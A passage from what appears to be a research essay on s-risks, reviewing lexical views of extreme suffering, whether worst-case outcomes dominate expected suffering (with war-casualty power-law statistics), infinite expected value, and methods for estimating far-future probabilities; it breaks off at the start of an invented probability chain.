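Vinding collects several ways to resist this argument. The philosopher Justin Klocksiem thinks there is a break between discomfort and genuine pain, so one of the steps fails. Vinding argues that such a break need not be arbitrary, because hedonists, who think that only pleasant and unpleasant experiences matter, already accept a similar one. For them, no number of neutral moments is as bad as one slightly unpleasant moment.

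Other philosophers suggest that each further mild pain adds less badness than the one before. If the first adds 1, the second ½, the third ¼ and so on, the total never exceeds 2, so a single torment with a badness of 3 is worse than any number of them. But then a headache seems to matter less because many strangers also have one. Vinding thinks a defender could say that headaches add up normally when we compare them with other headaches, and add less and less only when compared with something worse.

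Vinding's preferred reply draws on Simon Knutsson's work on degrees of truth. Imagine 100 small steps from unbearable suffering to mild discomfort. It might be true to a degree of only 0.01 that each state is lexically worse than the next. If the degrees add up, it is completely true that the first state is lexically worse than the last, even though no single step crosses a sharp line. I find this more believable than a sudden break, but it makes scenarios harder to rank. Vinding gives up the assumption that a single number can measure how bad each state is, and without such numbers we can't multiply magnitude by probability in the ordinary way.

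### Lexical views meet risk

The discussion so far assumes that we know which suffering will occur, but with s-risks we don't. Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, argues that this uncertainty is a problem for lexical views. Suppose D contains extreme suffering but has a one-in-a-million probability, while A, B and C contain only milder suffering. A lexical view would rank D first if D were certain. Huemer considers three ways such a view could handle the low probability.

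One option is to hold that any chance of extreme suffering outweighs any amount of milder suffering. D then ranks first even if its probability is one in a trillion, no matter how much milder suffering C contains. Huemer's general objection is that almost everything has some probability, so lesser reasons would hardly ever matter. He applies this to Derek Parfit's view that no quantity of lesser goods can make up for the loss of the best things in life, such as Mozart's music. Almost anyone has some chance of producing a masterpiece after enough training, so Parfit's view seems to imply that all charitable money should go to art and none to people whose lives are barely worth living.

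Someone could instead apply lexical priority only when the extreme suffering is certain. This avoids the problem but makes the view useless for ranking s-risks, because none of them is certain.

The remaining answer is to give extreme suffering absolute priority only when its probability is above some cut-off. Below the cut-off, milder suffering can outweigh it. Suppose the cut-off is 1%, and two unrelated space programmes each have a 0.9% chance of leading to extreme suffering. Each also has large enough benefits to be acceptable whether or not the other goes ahead. Together they carry a risk of about 1.8%, so doing both is absolutely forbidden. Huemer thinks that two acceptable actions shouldn't become unacceptable in combination unless one of them changes what the other does.

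Huemer credits an earlier version of the argument to Smith and Jackson (2006), whose *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* is about moral rules that allow no exceptions. In their central example, a skier is about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people, and the only way to save them is to shoot the skier. We don't know whether the skier is doing it on purpose. If killing an innocent person is always wrong, the problem is how sure we have to be that the skier isn't innocent before we shoot.

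We could apply the cut-off to the combined risk of everything people do, so that the first space programme uses up most of the permitted risk. Huemer replies that this would forbid the whole system of criminal trials. Even if courts convicted only when the chance of innocence was a thousandth of the cut-off, after millions of trials they would almost certainly have punished somebody innocent. If each jury had to allow for the risks taken by earlier juries, the standard of proof would rise with every trial.

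A risk threshold could apply to each potential victim separately, so that nobody may face more than, say, a 10% risk. Huemer imagines a soldier who can end a war either by shooting one man, who has a 10.1% chance of being an innocent non-combatant, or by destroying one of ten cities chosen at random by a computer. Each city has a million innocent inhabitants, but each inhabitant faces only a 10% risk, so the rule would require the soldier to destroy the chosen city. Such a rule would be especially bad for s-risks, which could have so many potential victims that the risk to each is tiny even if millions are certain to suffer.

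Huemer recommends giving up infinite priority for extreme suffering. If extreme suffering that is sure to happen has a large but finite weight *W*, a probability *p* of it has weight *p* × *W*. This is the expected-suffering formula with a very high value for intensity. *W* can be so large that milder suffering hardly ever outweighs a serious chance of torment, but because *W* is finite, not every remote chance of torment takes precedence.

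Vinding argues that lexical views need not make us spend everything on a narrow range of projects. Such a view can give extreme suffering priority over mild suffering without giving it priority over premature death or violations of rights. Even if reducing extreme suffering were our only goal, humanity would need many kinds of knowledge and better institutions to do it well.

Vinding also denies that we would have to ignore beings who seem to be suffering only mildly. We can't be sure from the outside, so some of them may be suffering extremely, and this possibility counts in proportion to its probability. Priorities would then change gradually from one group of beings to another. This makes lexical views easier to accept, but it doesn't remove Huemer's dilemma. On these views, a one in a trillion chance of torment still outweighs any amount of suffering that we *know* to be mild, though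 Vinding argues that we rarely know this.

If we represent extreme suffering as infinitely bad, every option with any chance of it comes out equally bad, because infinity times any positive probability is still infinity. A 20% chance of torment would be no worse than a 1% chance. Martin Smith's *How to Model Lexical Priority* (2025) avoids this by keeping separate totals for extreme and milder suffering. Applied to s-risks, this means comparing scenarios by expected extreme suffering and using milder suffering only to break ties. The 20% chance then ranks as worse, but even the smallest difference in expected extreme suffering still outweighs any difference in milder suffering.

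Smith therefore lets people ignore sufficiently small risks, but they can then end up ignoring a larger risk by dividing it into small ones, just as C dropped below the 10% threshold when we split it into ten variants. In his example, ten pills in a pile of ten million are poisoned, and the cut-off is one in five million. The chance of picking a poisoned pill is one in a million, which is too high to ignore, but the chance of picking any particular poisoned pill is one in ten million, which is below the cut-off.

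Smith proposes judging whether a risk is small enough to ignore by how abnormal the outcome would be, and using probabilities for the rest of the calculation. If there are poisoned pills in the pile, picking one would need no special explanation, so we can't ignore the danger however finely we divide it. For s-risks, we would have to judge how abnormal it would be for, say, a future civilisation to torture simulated minds, and I'm not sure that this is easier than estimating a probability. Stefánsson (2024), in *A trilemma for the lexical utility model of the precautionary principle*, identifies a different problem for people who apply lexical values to catastrophes: they must allow circular preferences, become unable to act, or let the smallest difference in value have extreme implications.

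### Is doubt about sentience part of the probability or the magnitude?

Suppose C contains a million units of suffering if the beings in it are sentient, but there is a 10% chance that they are. Its expected suffering then falls from 10,000 units to 1,000, the same as D's. We can record this reduction in two ways.

| Where we put the doubt | Probability | Magnitude (units) | Expected suffering (units) |
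|---|---|---|---|
| In the probability | 0.001 | 1,000,000 | 1,000 |
| In the magnitude | 0.01 | 100,000 | 1,000 |

Both rows give the same ranking by expected suffering. But somebody who ignores every scenario with a probability below 0.005 would ignore C in the first row and keep it in the second. If we define an s-risk as involving at least 500,000 units, C is an s-risk only in the first row. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, objects to ignoring improbable possibilities because the results inevitably depend on how we divide the possibilities up. Here the results depend on whether we list "C happens and the beings can suffer" as a separate possibility.

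If all the beings in C are of one kind, either all of them can suffer or none can, so the magnitude is either a million units or zero. The 100,000 in the second row is an average that could never occur, so the uncertainty about sentience should be counted in the probability. If C instead contains a thousand kinds of being in equal numbers, each with an independent 10% chance of being sentient, then about 100 kinds would be sentient, almost certainly between 70 and 130. The true magnitude would be close to 100,000 units, and the second row would be the better description.

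Doubts about whether different digital minds suffer are rarely fully independent, since one discovery about consciousness might settle the question for all of them. If we are sure that the beings suffer and doubt only how much their suffering should count, that doubt belongs in the estimate of magnitude.

Vinding gives an example of how much a cut-off can distort these decisions. We can help either a billion small beings, who have a 10% chance of being able to suffer extremely, or a million larger ones, whose chance is 51%. The expected number of beings who can suffer extremely is 100 million in the first group, almost 200 times the 510,000 in the second. But if we round 10% down to zero and 51% up to certainty, we will help the larger beings. Vinding thinks expected value is clearly better than rounding, though he doesn't think it should be our only guide, especially where the probabilities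 may be unreliable.

A doubt can also affect several scenarios at once. If D's victims are digital minds of the same kind as C's, D's expected suffering also falls to a tenth, from 1,000 units to 100. C is then first again with 1,000 units, and B moves into second place with 200 if its victims are animals whose ability to suffer we don't doubt.

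## Is most expected suffering found in the worst few outcomes?

In the original table of four scenarios, the worst 1% of outcomes consists of D and nearly all of C, and it accounts for 98% of the expected suffering. Anyone who believed the table's numbers could think only about those two scenarios.

The numbers are invented, so they can't show whether the worst few outcomes really account for most expected suffering. In *Is most expected suffering due to worst-case outcomes?*, Baumann uses the name "extreme outcome dominance hypothesis" for the claim that they do. He thinks that if the hypothesis is true, it is useful to study specific terrible scenarios and ways to prevent them. If it is false, he thinks people should look for strategies that do some good in many or all futures.

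### Measuring concentration

To state the hypothesis exactly, sort all possible futures from the most suffering to the least, and count down from the top until their probabilities add up to some fraction *q*. Let S(*q*) be the expected suffering that comes from those futures, so that S(1) is all of it. The worst fraction *q* then holds a share of

S(*q*) / S(1).

Any choice of *q* is arbitrary, and so is the share of expected suffering that counts as dominance. Baumann offers two possible tests: the worst 1% of outcomes contain more than 50% of expected suffering, or the worst 5% contain more than 80%. The four scenarios pass both, because the worst 1% contain 98% and the worst 5% contain 99%.

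He also suggests the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality. In the same notation it is

G = (2 / S(1)) × ∫₀¹ S(*q*) d*q* − 1.

G is 0 if every future contains the same amount of suffering and approaches 1 if a tiny fraction of futures contains nearly all the suffering. Baumann proposes 0.75 as a possible threshold for dominance and, for comparison, gives the Gini coefficient of global income as 0.61 to 0.68. G is 0.99 for the four scenarios.

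The Gini coefficient (G) can be high even when the worst few outcomes contain only a small share of the expected suffering. Suppose 80% of futures contain no suffering and the other 20% all contain the same amount. G is then 0.8, which passes Baumann's threshold, but the worst 1% of outcomes contains only 5% of the expected suffering. Since many possible futures may contain no suffering, for instance because nobody is alive, the share of expected suffering in the worst outcomes is a safer measure than G.

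### Outcomes or world states?

We could apply these measures to the amount of suffering that eventually occurs. Baumann thinks this might make the future look very unequal for reasons that have little to do with what anyone should work on, such as our uncertainty about the size of the universe.

Suppose civilisation is equally likely to end up in cooperation or conflict. In a universe of ordinary size, cooperation leads to 1 unit of suffering and conflict to 3. There is also a 1% chance that the universe is in effect a million times larger, which multiplies either figure by a million. The worst 1% of outcomes are then those in the large universe, and they account for 99.99% of the expected suffering. But nobody can change the size of the universe. If we first average over the two possible sizes, cooperation leads to about 10,000 expected units and conflict to about 30,000. The worst 1% of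 outcomes are then a small fraction of the futures with conflict, and they account for 1.5% of the expected suffering.

Baumann therefore prefers to ask about world states. A world state describes which values are powerful, how far the main actors cooperate and what their technology can do at some point, perhaps once civilisation has settled into a stable condition. We assign each state the amount of suffering we would expect from it given what we know today. He mentions other possible points, including the arrival of transformative AI and a date 100 or 200 years from now. He thinks the hypothesis is less likely to be true of world states than of final outcomes.

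This is partly arithmetic, because averaging can only lower the worst 1%'s share of expected suffering or leave it unchanged. The less detail a world state includes, the more we average. If we described future civilisations only by their technology, we would average a sadistic dictatorship with a peaceful federation that had the same technology, which would hide how bad the worst futures are. Baumann's version is more useful for choosing what to do, provided that the description includes whatever people could influence.

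### Sums, products and power laws

Extremes matter much more for some quantities than for others. Baumann compares four families of probability distribution. A normal distribution, or bell curve, typically arises when many independent factors add up, and a lognormal distribution when they multiply. An exponential distribution describes, for example, the wait for an event that is equally likely at every moment.

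The fourth family is the Pareto distribution, also known as a power law. Above some minimum *m*, the probability of exceeding a value *x* is

P(X > *x*) = (*m* / *x*)ᵃ,

where *a* is the Pareto index. If *a* is 2, a tenfold increase in *x* makes exceeding it a hundred times less likely. If *a* is 1, it becomes only ten times less likely.

| Distribution | Gini coefficient | Share held by the top 1% |
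|---|---|---|
| Normal (mean 100, standard deviation 15) | 0.08 | 1.4% |
| Exponential | 0.50 | 5.6% |
| Lognormal, σ = 1 | 0.52 | 9% |
| Lognormal, σ = 2 | 0.84 | 37% |
| Lognormal, σ = 3 | 0.97 | 75% |
| Lognormal, σ = 4 | 0.995 | 95% |
| Pareto, index 2 | 0.33 | 10% |
| Pareto, index 1.5 | 0.50 | 22% |
| Pareto, index 1.1 | 0.83 | 66% |

The parameter σ is the standard deviation of the quantity's natural logarithm, so it measures how widely the orders of magnitude vary. The exponential distribution and the Pareto distribution with index 1.5 have the same Gini coefficient, but the top 1% holds about four times as large a share of the total in the Pareto distribution.

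Baumann concludes that distributions concentrated enough to support the hypothesis are not especially common, but they do occur. The most likely candidates are lognormal distributions with σ of 2 or more and Pareto distributions with an index close to 1.

### Wars, disasters and crimes

Baumann starts by looking at whether the worst cases account for most of the harm from other bad things. He finds fairly strong evidence that war casualties have a heavy-tailed distribution, and judges it plausible, though not obvious, that people should concentrate on preventing the worst wars. Two of the papers he links to support a stronger conclusion.

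Cirillo and Taleb (2015), in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, collected 565 conflicts from the past two thousand years, each with more than 3,000 casualties. They fitted a distribution to the 331 largest and estimated a shape parameter of about 1.5, which gives a Pareto index of about 0.67, its reciprocal. Because historical casualty figures are unreliable, they also repeated the estimate 100,000 times, each time removing up to a tenth of these conflicts at random. The index stayed below 1 in more than 99% of the trials.

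*Fat tailed distributions for deaths in conflicts and disasters* (Chatterjee and Chakrabarti, 2016) reports exponents between 1.5 and 1.8 for both wars and natural disasters. These exponents describe the probability density, which falls one power faster than the probability of exceeding a value, so the Pareto index is 1 lower, between 0.5 and 0.8. *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (Clauset, 2019) fits a power law to the 51 wars between states from 1823 to 2003 that killed at least 7,061 soldiers. Its density exponent is 1.53, so the index is about 0.53.

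The three papers' estimates of the Pareto index are below 1, which means that wars ten times as large are less than ten times as rare. Each further order of magnitude therefore adds more to the average than the one before, so the distribution has no finite mean. All three papers also contain a number near 1.5 that is easy to mistake for the index. An index of 1.5 would put 22% of the deaths in the worst 1% of wars.

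Clauset illustrates heavy tails by imagining that Americans' heights followed a power law with the same average as now, about 1.7 metres. About 180 million people would be 17 centimetres tall, and one would be as tall as the Empire State Building. Someone measuring people in random order would record many tiny heights in a row, then one so large that the average jumped.

The Second World War accounts for about 41% of the deaths in wars recorded from 1816 to 2007 by the Correlates of War project, a widely used database. The project lists 16.6 million battle deaths for that war, and Chatterjee and Chakrabarti count 40.2 million deaths across the 662 wars of all kinds that it recorded in the period. The median war between states killed 7,900 people in battle.

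How concentrated the deaths are also depends on what counts as one event. *Toward a Unified Understanding of Casualty Distributions in Human Conflict* (2019) compares single violent events within wars to whole wars. The density exponent for single events is around 2.5, which makes the index about 1.5 and the mean finite. The exponent for whole wars is lower because a few wars contain both many events and unusually large ones. Applying these findings to future suffering therefore requires deciding whether a scenario is more like a single event or a whole war.

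The best reason to compare future suffering to war is that the two might grow in similar ways. *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars* (Clauset, Walter and colleagues, 2025) models each year's battle deaths as the previous year's multiplied by an escalation factor. In civil wars since 1946, a tenfold or even hundredfold rise from one year to the next was about as likely as a fall of the same size. Models without escalation did not produce wars as large as the real ones. Very large civil wars, however, tended to de-escalate, and the worst civil wars are less extreme than the worst wars between states. By analogy, future suffering could have a heavy tail if its causes multiply one another, unless something counteracts its growth as it gets larger.

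The tail may also change over time. Clauset finds that the decades of relative peace since 1945 are compatible with a constant risk of huge wars. Under his model, the pattern would have to last about another 100 years before we could be confident that the risk had changed. But *Changepoint analysis of historical battle deaths* (2019) describes one study that found a change after 1945 or 1950 for some definitions of a large war, and another that put the most likely date of a change at 1965. Even for wars, with two centuries of records, statisticians disagree about whether the past is a good guide to the tail.

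Baumann's other evidence supports a more moderate view. People prepare for severe natural disasters but hardly ever for conceivable extreme ones, such as an earthquake that kills half the population. Police forces spend a significant part, but not all, of their budgets on the worst crimes. These examples show where people direct their attention, which may not be where most of the harm is. People may neglect the most extreme disasters because they can't do much about them, or because nobody alive has seen one.

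Baumann considers the suffering that humans cause today a closer comparison. Many people regard factory farming as by far the largest source, but he finds this unclear once we count industrial fishing, insect farming and animals that people harm incidentally. If he is right, no single source dominates today. But these sources all exist in the same world, and the hypothesis is about how different possible worlds compare. Baumann notes this difference but expects the two questions to have similar answers, since today's sources of suffering were once only possible scenarios. The answers could still differ, because a future with ten equally large sources of suffering could be a million times worse than another future.

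### How many orders of magnitude?

Baumann isn't convinced that future suffering is more concentrated than war deaths. Someone could argue that it is because most futures contain almost no suffering compared with the physical maximum, which leaves room for a few to be vastly worse. But war deaths also span many orders of magnitude, and he doubts that the expected suffering in different world states clearly spans more than about six. He gives little weight to the fact that people have thought of specific mechanisms for extreme suffering, such as large-scale threats, because people can also tell detailed stories about a third world war. He recommends that a significant fraction of resources go to the worst cases and the rest to other outcomes.

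His tentative model for the amount of future suffering is a lognormal distribution, because suffering may be the product of many independent factors, such as the degree of conflict and the values people hold. He leaves σ open. For a lognormal distribution, the worst 1% of outcomes holds a share of

Φ(σ − 2.33),

where Φ(*z*) is the probability that a normally distributed variable lies less than *z* standard deviations above its mean. The 2.33 is there because 1% of a normal distribution lies more than 2.33 standard deviations above the mean.

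If σ is 2, the Gini coefficient is 0.84, so the hypothesis passes that test. But it fails Baumann's other two tests, because the worst 1% of outcomes holds only 37% of expected suffering and the worst 5% holds 64%. It passes the 1% test only if σ is above 2.33, and the 5% test only if σ is above 2.49.

A lognormal distribution has no largest value and no smallest value above zero, so to work out what six orders of magnitude would imply, we have to decide how much of the distribution they are meant to cover.

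| What spans six orders of magnitude | σ | Worst 1% holds | Worst 5% holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| The middle 95% of outcomes | 3.5 | 88% | 97% |
| Everything within three σ of the middle (99.7% of outcomes) | 2.3 | 49% | 74% |

Baumann's moderate conclusion fits the second row well. In the first row, the worst 1% of outcomes accounts for seven times as much expected suffering as all other outcomes combined, and a balanced approach looks hard to justify on these grounds alone. His doubt about the span therefore can't support his conclusion until we know which reading he means. The span may also be less than six orders of magnitude. If it were four, the worst 1% would account for 51% of expected suffering on the first reading and 21% on the second.

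A span of four orders of magnitude can arise even when each factor spans only two. Suppose the four factors of magnitude (number, intensity, duration and weight) vary independently, and each has a lognormal distribution whose middle 95% covers a factor of 100. Their product has a σ of 2.35, so its middle 95% covers about four orders of magnitude rather than eight, because the factors rarely take extreme values together. With that spread, the worst 1% of outcomes holds half of the expected suffering.

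Bostrom's two estimates of how many people could live in the future differ by 36 orders of magnitude, far more than six. Uncertainty about how much suffering counts in a new kind of mind adds little to the span, because we average over it before comparing world states. But whether a civilisation fills space with minds is part of the world state, so uncertainty about that does widen the span. This makes the wider reading at least as plausible as the narrower one.

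The lognormal model also leaves out futures with no suffering. If half of futures contain none, the worst 1% of all futures are the worst 2% of those that contain some. With a σ of 2.3, their share of expected suffering rises from 49% to 60%.

### The case for focusing on the worst cases

DiGiovanni, drawing partly on work by Gloor, makes two claims to support focusing on worst-case outcomes. The first is that a relatively small set of factors accounts for a large fraction of expected future suffering, and that people alive today can influence those factors. The second is that steering a worst-case future toward a typical (median) one could prevent many times more suffering than steering a typical future toward one without suffering.

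If the first claim is false, there may be no single event that people could prevent to avoid most of the suffering. DiGiovanni compares this to mental illness. If most cases have no common root cause, someone trying to improve mental health may have to choose among many treatments for many conditions.

He gives two arguments for the second claim. First, if no s-risk occurs, future people may end most severe suffering anyway, because they will have better technology and, if past trends continue, care about more kinds of beings. Working on the typical future is then less urgent than preventing an irreversible disaster. Second, even if today's causes of suffering persist, the observable universe probably contains little suffering compared with what it could contain. As far as anyone knows, no civilisation has yet settled space and created minds that vastly outnumber the animals on Earth-like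 planets. Someone who rejects both arguments has more reason to work on ending the kinds of suffering that exist now, for which we also have more direct evidence.

The second claim can be true even if the worst outcomes don't hold most of the expected suffering. In a lognormal distribution with a σ of 1, the future at the edge of the worst 1% contains about ten times as much suffering as the median future. Improving that future to the median would prevent about nine times as much suffering as removing all suffering from the median future. But this comparison leaves out how likely each future is. The worst 1% of outcomes holds only 9% of expected suffering, while the middle half holds about a third.

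DiGiovanni acknowledges that the case rests on an implicit assumption that the worst futures are likely enough to matter in practice. He also lists reasons to think they are very unlikely, such as the lack of direct evidence and the fact that most agents want things other than suffering. So his comparison can't replace an estimate of the probabilities, but it does answer the assumption that improving an ordinary future by some percentage is always as valuable as improving a terrible one by the same percentage.

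### How many scenarios fit in the worst 1%?

Even if the worst 1% of outcomes holds most expected suffering, it may contain many different scenarios. Vinding makes this point in the Center for Reducing Suffering's *On fat-tailed distributions and s-risks*, using US income and wealth as examples. Incomes have a heavy-tailed distribution, but by his figures the top 20% of earners received about half of all income in 2019. Wealth is more concentrated. In 2007 the richest 1% of Americans owned 35% of it, the next 4% owned 27%, and the bottom 60% owned less than 5%.

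A lognormal distribution with a σ of 2 closely matches these wealth figures, with the top 1% holding 37% of the total and the top 5% holding 64%. If future suffering were as concentrated as American wealth, we could safely pay little attention to the mildest 60% of futures, but we could not ignore everything outside the worst 1%.

Vinding's most extreme example is word frequency. In a standard collection of American English texts, "the" makes up about 7% of all the words, and the 135 most common words make up half, though they are only 0.27% of the different words in the collection. But someone who tried to prevent 135 different sources of suffering would hardly have a narrow focus. Vinding thinks a heavy tail supports a focus that is narrow relative to everything that could happen, but not one that is narrow in absolute terms.

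In the four-scenario example, the worst 1% contains only two scenarios, C and D, because the table has so few rows. If we split C into a hundred variants, the worst 1% would contain about a hundred scenarios but the same expected suffering. A share such as 98% therefore describes how concentrated expected suffering is by probability, and we can't use it to count the separate things somebody would have to prevent.

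That depends on causes, the subject of DiGiovanni's first claim. A hundred variants of C might all require that one group gains permanent control over space and doesn't care about suffering, in which case preventing that would prevent them all. If each variant has its own cause, Vinding's warning applies in full, and a broad strategy may do more good than a narrow one. Baumann's hypothesis could be true in either case.

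### When the expected amount is infinite

Baumann's measure of concentration is undefined when the Pareto index is 1 or less, because it divides S(*q*) by S(1) and both are infinite. This is true for every *q* above zero, so even the worst millionth of outcomes holds an infinite amount of expected suffering. The formula for the Gini coefficient, 1/(2*a* − 1), gives 1 when the index is exactly 1 and impossible values above 1 when it is between 0.5 and 1.

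For wars, there is a way out, because a war can't kill more people than there are. Cirillo and Taleb use this limit to calculate a finite mean. If *L* is the smallest number of casualties they consider and *H* is the world population, they replace each casualty figure *Y* with

Z = L − H × ln((H − Y) / (H − L)).

This leaves small and medium wars nearly unchanged but stretches the scale near the top, so that a war that killed everyone would lie at infinity. They fitted a heavy-tailed distribution to the stretched figures, then converted it back to the original scale and calculated the mean. After they adjusted past wars for population growth, the mean for wars above 145,000 casualties was about 37 million. The simple average of the recorded wars was about 18 million, because the record doesn't contain the largest wars that could happen.

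The same method would be much less helpful for s-risks. When Cirillo and Taleb raised the assumed population from 7.2 billion to 9 billion, the mean rose by less than a tenth, but nobody knows the upper limit of future suffering nearly that well. Take a Pareto distribution with an index of 0.5, close to Clauset's estimate for wars, running from 1 unit to a maximum of *H*. Its mean is exactly √*H*, so raising the maximum from a million units to a trillion raises the mean from 1,000 to a million. An uncertainty of 36 orders of magnitude in the maximum, like the gap between Bostrom's figures, would leave the expected suffering uncertain by 18 orders of magnitude.

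Wilkinson (2022), in *The unexpected value of the future*, argues that the expected value of humanity's future may be undefined, counting good lives as positive and miserable ones as negative. If both tails of the distribution are heavy enough, the good outcomes contribute plus infinity and the bad outcomes contribute minus infinity, and these have no defined sum. This can happen even though every possible future has a finite value.

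His argument starts from a date so distant that we have no specific evidence about anything after it. Suppose humanity survives until then and lives in many isolated groups, perhaps in different galaxies. Each group can found new groups and can also die out, and founding is at least as likely as dying out. The more groups there are, the less likely it is that all of them die. Wilkinson shows that the total number of years these groups survive can then have a tail so heavy that its mean is infinite. As a simpler stand-in, he uses what he calls the Aquila game, in which the probability density of a value *v* is

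p(*v*) = *a* / (*b* + |*v*|¹·⁵),

with *a* and *b* positive constants. For large values the density falls with an exponent of 1.5, so each tail has a Pareto index of 0.5.

Wilkinson accepts that growth may not be able to continue forever, or that some physical disaster could destroy all the groups at once. But he thinks we don't know that either is true, and any probability above zero that the model is right makes the whole expectation undefined. People are most likely to disagree with him about this step. If what we know about physics rules out endless growth, we can give the model a probability of zero and the problem goes away, but it remains if physics only makes endless growth very unlikely.

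Ordinary expected value theory then can't compare any two options. In Wilkinson's example, two breakfast cereals have exactly the same effect on the future, yet the theory doesn't imply that choosing one is as good as choosing the other. Nor does it imply that saving a child's life is better than doing nothing. If we count only suffering, the expectation is infinite instead of undefined, but that hardly helps, because all options with any chance of such a future come out equally bad.

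Wilkinson considers two kinds of repair. The one he favours lines up the possible outcomes of two options from worst to best and compares them at each percentile. If v₁(P) and v₂(P) are the values that the options reach at percentile P, option 1 is at least as good as option 2 when

lim (ε → 0) ∫ from ε to 1 − ε of [v₁(P) − v₂(P)] dP ≥ 0.

The formula leaves out a small fraction ε at both ends and then lets ε shrink. If saving the child adds the same value to every possible future, the difference is positive at every percentile, so saving the child is better. But the formula makes a slight change in the odds that future lives are good instead of miserable infinitely important, so the extreme outcomes outweigh any finite benefit today.

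The other repair is to let each further unit of value count for less as the total grows, whether positive or negative. A million units of suffering would still be worse than a thousand, but less than a thousand times worse. Wilkinson uses the square root of the value as an example, which doesn't quite give the Aquila game a finite expectation, though a cube root does. If we take the cube root of each magnitude in the four scenarios before multiplying by its probability, B ranks first with 1.26, followed by C with 1, A with 0.5 and D with 0.001. The worst 1% of outcomes then accounts for about 36% of the total instead of 98%.

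## How can the probability of a far-future outcome be estimated?

Probabilities for real scenarios are hard to estimate because no s-risk has ever happened, so there are no past cases to count. People who study human extinction have the same difficulty and have worked on it for longer. Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood of Existential Hazards*, examined 67 published claims about 13 kinds of hazard, from asteroid impacts to nuclear war, and compared the methods behind them. Their review focused on extinction and the collapse of civilisation, but most of the methods work the same way for any unprecedented event.

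Most researchers in this field treat a probability as a degree of belief. They start with a prior, the probability they would give before looking at the evidence, and update it as they get evidence. The prior hardly matters when there is plenty of evidence, but there is so little about the far future that most of the final estimate may come from the prior.

How accurate a probability estimate must be depends on its use. In *Probabilities, Methodologies and the Evidence Base in Existential Risk Assessments*, Rowe and Beard (2018) say that prediction needs an accurate estimate. Prioritisation, they think, may only require policy makers to know which of two catastrophes is more likely. Coordination needs only an estimate that enough people can agree on.

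S-risks can't be ranked by their order of probability alone. Scenario C is more likely than Scenario D, but D is a thousand times worse, so D could still rank higher.

A ranking should also leave out published probabilities that weren't meant as best guesses. According to Rowe and Beard, Martin Hellman deliberately understated the probability of nuclear war so that more people would take his estimate seriously. The economist Nicholas Stern chose an extinction probability to support the highest discount rate he thought justifiable.

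Beard and colleagues informally rated each method on rigour (how well it uses the evidence), uncertainty (how well it handles doubt), accessibility (whether a small research group could apply it) and utility (whether the results help people decide and communicate).

| Method | Rigour | Uncertainty | Accessibility | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purely analytical arguments | Very low | Very low | High | Very low |
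| Extrapolation and toy models | Low | Low | High | Low |
| Fault trees | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Bayesian networks | High/medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Adapting large existing models | High | High | Very low | High |
| One person's opinion | Low/medium | Very low | High | Low |
| Simple surveys of experts | Medium | Low | Medium | Low |
| Weighted averages of opinions | Low/medium | Low | Low | Low |
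| Structured work with experts | High/medium | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Prediction markets | Medium | Low | Medium | Low |

These ratings are opinions. Rowe and Beard rated extrapolation from past data highly for rigour in 2018, but it got a low rating two years later. Still, the most rigorous methods in the table are also the hardest to apply. Beard, Rowe and Fox accept this trade-off in *Existential Risk Assessment* (2020), a reply to a critic, but argue that the field could easily improve on both rigour and ease of use.

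### Precedents and past frequencies

The simplest method is to count past occurrences. If an event has happened five times in 10,000 years, its probability is about one in 2,000 per year, assuming conditions stay the same. Researchers have done this for asteroid impacts and supervolcanic eruptions. Where the record contains only smaller events, they can assume a distribution and extend it to larger ones, as they have done for wars using power laws.

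According to the summary of *Quantifying the Probability of Existential Catastrophe*, a paper by Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, the most severe catastrophes have never happened, so we can't estimate their probability from past events. Extending a curve from known wars to larger wars is already risky. To extend it to the treatment of digital minds, we would have to assume that wars and the treatment of digital minds belong on the same curve.

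Slavery, factory farming and wars are the obvious precedents for s-risks. Slavery lasted thousands of years, but governments abolished it in law almost everywhere within about two centuries, so large-scale exploitation can end. Factory farming grew as technology improved, and its victims have no political voice. Wars show how far deliberate harm can escalate. All three are evidence about whether powerful groups will hurt others when it suits them, which is only part of what an s-risk requires.

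To turn these precedents into a frequency, we would also need the cases in which people had both the power and a motive to exploit some group but left it alone. Nobody has a list of those cases. If we counted only the three atrocities, the frequency would be 100%, because we chose each case for being an atrocity.

The set of past cases we compare with is the reference class, and the result can depend almost entirely on which one we choose. Suppose we want the probability of an s-risk in the next hundred years and use a rule that goes back to Laplace. If *n* periods have passed without the event, and every underlying frequency seemed equally plausible beforehand, the probability of at least one event in the next *m* periods is

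*m* / (*n* + *m* + 1).

| Reference class | *n* | *m* | Probability in the next 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centuries since our species appeared | 3,000 | 1 | 0.03% |
| Centuries of recorded history | 50 | 1 | 1.9% |
| Decades since the first spaceflight | 7 | 10 | 56% |

Each row is based on the same fact, that no s-risk has happened yet. The last figure is absurd as an estimate, but it reflects the sensible idea that if s-risks require spacecraft or computers, the thousands of centuries without either provide very little evidence about how likely s-risks are.

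Even a well-chosen reference class can mislead when the record is short. In an example Rowe and Beard take from Gordon Woo, a catastrophe has a probability of 0.004 per year and we have 100 years of data, so there is a 67% chance that the record contains no such event and we underestimate the danger. Woo suggests counting near misses too, but somebody has to decide what counts as one, such as whether an aeroplane must come within two metres of a building or within one. This is harder for s-risks, since it isn't clear what factory farming would have had to be like to count as a near miss.

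Researchers who estimate extinction risk also face a bias called the anthropic shadow. If a catastrophe had wiped out our ancestors, nobody would be here to record it, so such events look rarer in the record than they are. This bias should matter less for s-risks, because a future full of suffering beings could still have many observers.

A few philosophers have tried to estimate the probability of far-future outcomes without relying on a historical record of catastrophes. One version of the doomsday argument treats our place among all humans who will ever live as random, so there is only a 5% chance that we are among the first 5%. If about 100 billion people have been born so far, there is a 95% chance that fewer than 1.9 trillion are still to come. If all of the 10¹⁶ lives that Bostrom estimates are possible on Earth came to exist, we would be among the first 0.001%, which the argument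 implies is very unlikely.

This would count against any future with astronomical numbers of people, happy or miserable. But Beard and colleagues report that people have used such arguments to support very different claims, from a less than 2.5% chance that humanity will die out within 5,100 years to a 20% chance that it will die out within the next century. They think the arguments can at most help someone choose a prior. For s-risks, we would also have to decide whether digital minds belong in the same reference class as us.

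### Chains of conditional probabilities

If we can't estimate the probability of the whole scenario, we can divide it into steps. Here is an invented chain for an s-risk that involves digital minds:

1. By 2050, AI systems can do nearly all the intellectual work that people do now (0.5).
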